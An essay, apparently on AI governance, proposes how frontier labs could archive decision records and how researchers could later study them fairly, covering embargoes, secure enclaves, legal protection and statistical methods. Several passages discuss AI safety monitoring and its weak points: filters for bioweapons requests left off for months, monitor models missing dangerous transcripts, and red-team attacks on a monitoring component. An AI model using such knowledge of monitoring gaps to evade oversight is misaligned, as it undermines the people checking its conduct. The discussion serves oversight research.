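Ten years would be a reasonable embargo. It is twice the Federal Reserve's five-year delay, which did not stop committee members from becoming more cautious. It is also longer than the four years that California generally allows for suits under its Unfair Competition Law. Most participants will still be alive to be interviewed when it ends. The embargo should begin on the date of the decision, because a lab could delay a start date tied to the end of a project.

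The trigger for opening a file needs a definition that the lab doesn't get to interpret. For example, the archive's director could open the file when a regulator confirms that a model contributed to a death. The archive should open several comparable files, chosen at random, at the same time so that researchers don't see only the failures.

Government statistics agencies have long used secure facilities. At the US Census Bureau's research data centres, approved researchers analyse confidential records in a locked room, and staff check every result before it leaves. A lab's archive could work the same way, with the archive's staff checking the results.

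In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested a technical way to evaluate a model while protecting both parties' secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the pilot, which examined Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI didn't want Google to see its test questions, and Google didn't want AVERI to see the model's weights. Both approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner should not be able to read. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

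The enclave kept the questions and weights confidential, but AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's code and had to rely on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was running as promised. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The computing overhead was under 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

Decision records could use a similar arrangement. A researcher might write a program that counts how often forecasts of serious misuse exceeded 10% before a release, and the lab would approve the program and share only the totals. Someone also has to read the recorded reasons, which is harder than counting, and an approved reader in a locked room would do that better than a program. An enclave also doesn't block a subpoena, because a court can order the lab to produce the originals.

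In July 2026 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed "process reviews", which would be closer to a study of decisions. Outsiders would examine each change a lab made during a training run, what staff had seen beforehand and how they responded to it. MINT Research reports that Apollo expects the reviews to cause little delay, since reviewers could work while the training continued. The reviewers would need the dated notes that a decision record contains.

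### Secrets that need different treatment

Different parts of the file need different access rules, because a single rule would keep harmless material closed for decades or open dangerous material too soon. Trade secrets, such as training methods and computing budgets, mostly lose their value as newer models replace old ones, so a fixed embargo is usually enough to protect them. During a lawsuit, a judge can also limit who sees them.

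Dangerous technical detail may never become safe to publish. A way past a filter for biological weapons requests could still work on a later model, and somebody may still run software with a flaw from 2026. The lab should put such details in a separate annex and describe them in general terms in the main file. In the invented release, readers need to know that filters missed 6 of 20 harmful requests, but they don't need the wording of those six. Someone outside the lab with the right clearance should check that the lab hasn't also put harmless but embarrassing material in the annex.

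Staff privacy is harder to protect, because job titles identify senior people and colleagues know who dissented. Junior employees can appear under code names, and the archive can hold the key. Any colleague could guess which executive a code name refers to, so a longer embargo on executives' private forms is better than a code name that wouldn't hide them. Questions about sleep, mood or personal stakes should be optional, and the lab should never use the answers in a performance review.

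### Whether the law should protect these records

Supporters of a legal shield can argue that it does victims very little harm. If staff won't write candid estimates without protection, then removing the shield would leave plaintiffs with no estimates to obtain. With the shield, the lab and later researchers can learn from them. Pilots' willingness to report their own mistakes to NASA supports this view, though reporting also helps them avoid penalties.

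Critics can answer that labs would not limit the shield to new documents. Staff might move a frank email about a dangerous test into a protected form, where a person harmed by the model could never find it. Discovery has also given researchers some of their best evidence about corporate decisions. The University of California, San Francisco library holds more than 14 million tobacco industry documents, most of which became public through lawsuits. When the police asked for the Boston tapes, McConville's children had waited almost forty years to learn who killed their mother, and no historian's embargo should make a victim wait that long.

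A narrow legal shield seems defensible. It would cover private forecasts and interviews for a fixed period if the lab deposited them with an approved archive within days of the decision. It would not cover test results, machine logs, minutes, incident reports or messages that staff would have sent anyway. A judge could open protected material to investigate a crime, or when a victim had no other way to prove a claim. A lab that altered or destroyed part of the file would lose protection for all of it.

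Until Congress passes something like this, staff should assume that an opponent will read what they write on the form. The head of safeguards can still include the 30% estimate, along with why release might be justified anyway and what would happen if the filters failed. Then if someone quotes the estimate, its context will be in the same document. The lab's lawyers should review the blank form before anyone uses it.

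## Analysing the records later

A researcher who opens an archive after a ten-year embargo already knows what became of the models, and is as prone to hindsight bias as the people who made the decisions. The main protection is to first choose which decisions to study, then have reviewers judge each one from what was in the file when it was made, and only then bring in the outcomes. Registering this plan and the reviewers' form before opening any file keeps the researcher from changing the questions to fit what the files show.

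### Fixing the sample

The sample should come from a register, a numbered list of every decision that meets the lab's rule for opening a record. Staff add each decision to the register as soon as the question arises.

Suppose a register lists 60 decisions, and a public incident followed 6 of them. The researcher takes all 6 and draws 12 of the other 54 at random. Reviewers find that the deciders had not seen an important test result in 4 of the 6 cases and in 3 of the 12. Each of the 12 represents 4.5 decisions without an incident, so it gets a weight of 4.5. The estimate for the whole register is therefore 4 + 3 × 4.5 = 17.5 decisions out of 60, or 29%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 7 out of 18, or 39%, and using only the incidents would give 67%.

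In the weighted figures, trouble followed 23% of the decisions with an unseen result (4 of 17.5) and 5% of the others (2 of 42.5). With only 18 files, chance could explain the difference.

Incident counts also need a defined total. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Nobody can calculate a meaningful incident rate until Anthropic says what the runs covered. A larger scan of 481 million transcripts found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

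### Judging the file as it stood

Someone who will not rate the decisions prepares the files by removing everything written after each decision, including later edits and any file name that mentions an incident.

A published report can change within days. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and edited it on April 10. One edit clarified that staff had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system when testing it. A reviewer who read the edited text might think that readers on April 7 had understood this. METR (2026) published separate reviews of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, one based on the report as received and one that allowed for changes METR expected. It recommended the first to readers.

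Reviewers also need the rules that applied when a decision was made. When Anthropic updated its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The update also extended the interval to six months, so a reviewer with only the new policy would not see that the evaluations were late.

At least two reviewers then score each file independently, say from 1 to 7, on whether the deciders considered real alternatives, used the evidence they had, made reasonable forecasts and answered objections. Reviewers should also write down whether they recognise the case and what they think happened next. The researcher can then check whether the results change when scores from reviewers who knew the outcome are excluded.

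For famous decisions, almost everyone in the field will already know the outcome. Researchers could recruit reviewers from nuclear safety or medicine, or add an AI model whose training data ends before the outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so without web access the model should have no information about OpenAI's August pause. The researcher should first test the model with questions about that summer, in case its training included later material. Fable's developer also competes with OpenAI, which is a reason to use models from several developers.

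After the reviewers submit their scores, the researcher reveals the outcomes and asks them to score the decisions again. Suppose the average for a release that ended in an incident falls from 5.2 to 3.9. The 1.3-point drop is an estimate of the reviewers' outcome bias. Some of the drop could be legitimate if the outcome drew their attention to a page they had overlooked, so reviewers should have to cite that page. The study still uses the first score as its finding about the decision.

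### Scoring forecasts and memories

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The researcher writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the forecast probability, and squares the result. The average over all forecasts runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula gives figures twice as large, so researchers must state which version they use.

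The table adds three forecasts to the misuse estimates from the invented release.

| Event | Happened? | Head of product | Score | Head of safeguards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse within 90 days | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Rival offers a comparable model by September 1 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Filters miss at most 1 in 20 harmful requests by July 15 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
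| A million customers by August 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | | 0.13 |

The head of safeguards has the better average, despite a worse score on misuse, but four forecasts are far too few to rank anybody. Without the forecast about filters, the head of product would lead by 0.06 to 0.11.

Brier scores are also a poor test of judgment about disasters. If serious misuse follows 5% of releases, a forecaster who knows the risk and always says 5% can expect a score of 0.0475, while one who ignores it and always says 0% can expect 0.05. It would take a very long record to tell them apart. The list of forecasts should therefore include more common events that bear on safety, such as whether a filter will pass its next test.

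Hindsight is simpler to measure, as the recalled probability minus the recorded one. If the head of security wrote 10% before the release and, after an incident, remembers having said 25%, the shift is 15 percentage points. If the event did not happen, hindsight should lower the remembered probability, so the researcher reverses the sign before averaging. The change in odds is also worth reporting. Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds (from 1:9 to 1:3), whereas the same 15-point shift from 50% to 65% does not quite double them.

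People also misremember numbers for reasons other than knowing the outcome. To allow for this, the interviewer can ask them to recall forecasts whose deadline has not yet passed, since they don't yet know those outcomes. The researcher can then compare the errors in those memories with the errors for events that have been decided.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose each release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. A lab that made 20 releases would then have a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of causing no serious harm. If the risk were 10% per release, the chance would still be 12%.

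A researcher who sees 20 clean releases can also work backwards to the highest rate that is still plausible. By the usual convention, this is the rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

With 20 clean releases, the 95% upper bound is about 14%, or roughly one release in seven. Dividing 3 by the number of clean releases is easier to remember and gives nearly the same answer, 15%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 clean releases, or almost 15 years at four a year, and getting it below 1% would take 299.

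Even these figures are optimistic, because releases from one lab share staff, safeguards and suppliers, so each provides less evidence than an independent release would. The four cases in Anthropic's larger scan all occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web treats them as a supply problem rather than as four independent failures.

A study of how well a lab decides therefore has to use events more common than catastrophes, such as near misses, missed tests and unanswered objections. These are in the file only if staff recorded them.

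### Explaining a single decision

When a decision has no useful comparison group, political scientists use process tracing. They set out rival explanations of the decision, work out what dated evidence each would leave behind, and check which of that evidence exists. For OpenAI's two-week training pause, the predictions of each explanation might look like this.

| Evidence | If the Hugging Face attack caused the pause | If the finding about Astra caused it |
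|---|---|---|
| First message proposing a pause | July, soon after the attack | After the first worrying tests of Astra |
| Work that stopped | Any training in which agents could reach outside systems | Mainly work on Astra |
| Conditions for restarting | Better isolation and monitoring | Safeguards for Astra's hacking ability |

Some evidence can rule out an explanation without proving its rival. If the first message was sent before anyone had tested Astra, the finding about Astra can't have prompted it. Other evidence, such as an email ordering the pause "because of Hugging Face", would almost prove an explanation if found, but its absence would prove little, since the order may have been spoken.

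Most documents fall in between, and the researcher has to weigh them. Suppose both explanations start out equally likely, and the file contains a list of restart conditions that are all about isolation. If the researcher thinks such a list is 80% likely under the attack explanation and 20% likely under the other, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the attack, a probability of 80%. Those likelihoods are judgments, so the researcher should write them down before reading the list. The researcher should also consider at least one explanation the lab has not offered, such as a shortage of computing power, and allow for several causes at once.

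To analyse minutes from many meetings, researchers need to code them, which means having readers sort each item into categories. The study of eleven Israeli boards used only one coder. If two coders work independently, a researcher can measure how much the result depends on who reads the minutes. Suppose two coders read the same 100 items and mark whether anybody objected. They agree on 90 items, 15 with an objection and 75 without. In the other 10, each coder marks 5 objections that the other does not.

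The two readers agree on 90% of items, but much of that agreement would happen by chance, because most items contain no objection. Each reader marks an objection in 20% of items, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved, which here is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Many researchers would accept a kappa of 0.69, though the cut-offs are conventions. A reader who never marked an objection would still agree with a careful colleague on 80% of items, but their kappa would be 0.

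The researcher should calculate kappa before the two readers discuss their differences, and have a third person settle the rest.

### When the archive misleads

Staff may write a record to impress later readers. The best check is to compare it with machine logs and other data that nobody wrote for an audience. A researcher can randomly sample statements from each record, such as those about who had read the safety report, and report what share they could confirm from the logs.

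Missing files are easier to spot when a rule fixes what should exist. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an online post, argues that Anthropic's policy at the time required it to discuss the model's effect on its risk analysis within 30 days of certain internal uses. The post may have misread the rule, but nobody could have raised the question without the rule and its deadline. For a lab's private files, a numbered register shows which ones are missing. The researcher can also calculate each result twice, assuming first that none of the missing files contain the feature being counted and then that all of them do. If 12 of 52 surviving files contain an unanswered objection and 8 more are missing, the true share for all 60 lies between 20% (12 of 60) and 33% (20 of 60).

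Labs that let researchers in are probably better run than labs that refuse, or at least more confident. They may also look worse, because they disclose more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures of its own safeguards. A table of disclosed failures by company would partly reflect how open each company is. Researchers can compare participating labs with others on facts that every lab must publish or that outsiders can observe, such as the time between a test and a release. They should not extend other findings beyond the labs they studied.

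Recording may change the decisions, as transcripts seem to have changed debate at the Federal Reserve. A lab could test this by introducing decision records team by team, in random order. It would need to compare teams on something it can measure without the new records, such as the number of tests a team runs before a launch, which is already logged. If teams run more tests once they start keeping records, that is good for safety, but the archive then does not show how the lab used to behave.

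AI tools will do much of the reading, since no team of historians can get through millions of transcripts. People checking such a tool's work can miss records that it overlooked, as Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations illustrates. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters for biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, which roughly 50,000 people could access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything they wrote, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model had flagged all of these transcripts, so reading them could not reveal any misuse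 it had failed to flag.

Reading the flagged transcripts measures false alarms, but not how many dangerous conversations the model missed. Reading unflagged transcripts at random would help only a little. Even if 299 of them all proved harmless, the 95% upper bound on the share that are dangerous would be just under 1%, and 1% of 133 million exchanges is 1.3 million. A better check is to add known dangerous conversations to the records and count how many the model flags.

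Mowshowitz describes a second filtering stage in Anthropic's monitoring of its own models that cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also lost most of the genuine hits. A researcher who uses such a filter on an archive should publish the share of planted cases it missed alongside the findings.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own decisions

Anthropic's policy already requires each Risk Report to review certain past decisions to use models internally. But under the policy, Anthropic judges these decisions "in light of" new information, which is the last stage of the procedure, without first judging them from the file as it stood at the time.

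Anthropic had nothing to review in the February 2026 report because it was the first. The company wrote in it that later reports would generally cover decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying more capable models, which is broader than the policy's clause on internal use.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report described how the company reviews a model before using it internally. The review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people. Its evidence comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. For Model 2, the company began with limited use in places with better controls. This description covers how the decisions were made, including where the evidence came from, which a later reviewer needs to know.

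The report's clearest judgment about the past concerns the missing filters. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it wrote that the earlier report had not considered the contractors' platforms, and that it now assessed the February risk as low. In this case the company kept its original and revised judgments separate, so a reader can find both ratings and the discovery that explains the difference.

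To judge the February report fairly, a reviewer would also need to separate facts nobody could have known from facts the company had but the report's authors had not looked for. By then, a setting in Anthropic's own systems had kept the filters off for about nine months. It had also turned off the logging, which made the gap harder to find. A new risk rating can't show whether the authors should have found the gap, because that depends on what they checked and whom they asked.

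Re-rating the risk is also different from reviewing the decision. In February Anthropic rated the risk from new types of biological and chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and carried on. A low rating for known types of these weapons would probably not have changed its plans either, but only the people who made the decision could have recorded that at the time.

The report that made this correction also raised the misalignment rating, but the higher rating updated the company's view of the present after the summer's incidents. The Next Web quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. A coder who logged both changes as corrections of February would therefore misclassify the rating change.

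The report also contains a little evidence of dissent, in a review by Claude that Anthropic printed with it. Claude had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to the review, the decision to raise the risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This is valuable, but it is an AI model's summary of other people's messages. A historian would want the messages themselves or, better, each person's objection in their own words.

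Anthropic could make its look back much more useful by doing it in two steps. First, two employees who had no part in a decision would read only the file from the date it was made and write down whether the decision was reasonable. Others would then add what the company has learned since and whether it would decide the same way again. Anthropic already sets a coverage date for each Risk Report, no more than 30 days before publication, so its staff are used to separating what a report covers from what came later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Risk Reports still largely rely on self-reporting, so outsiders should choose the decisions from the register.
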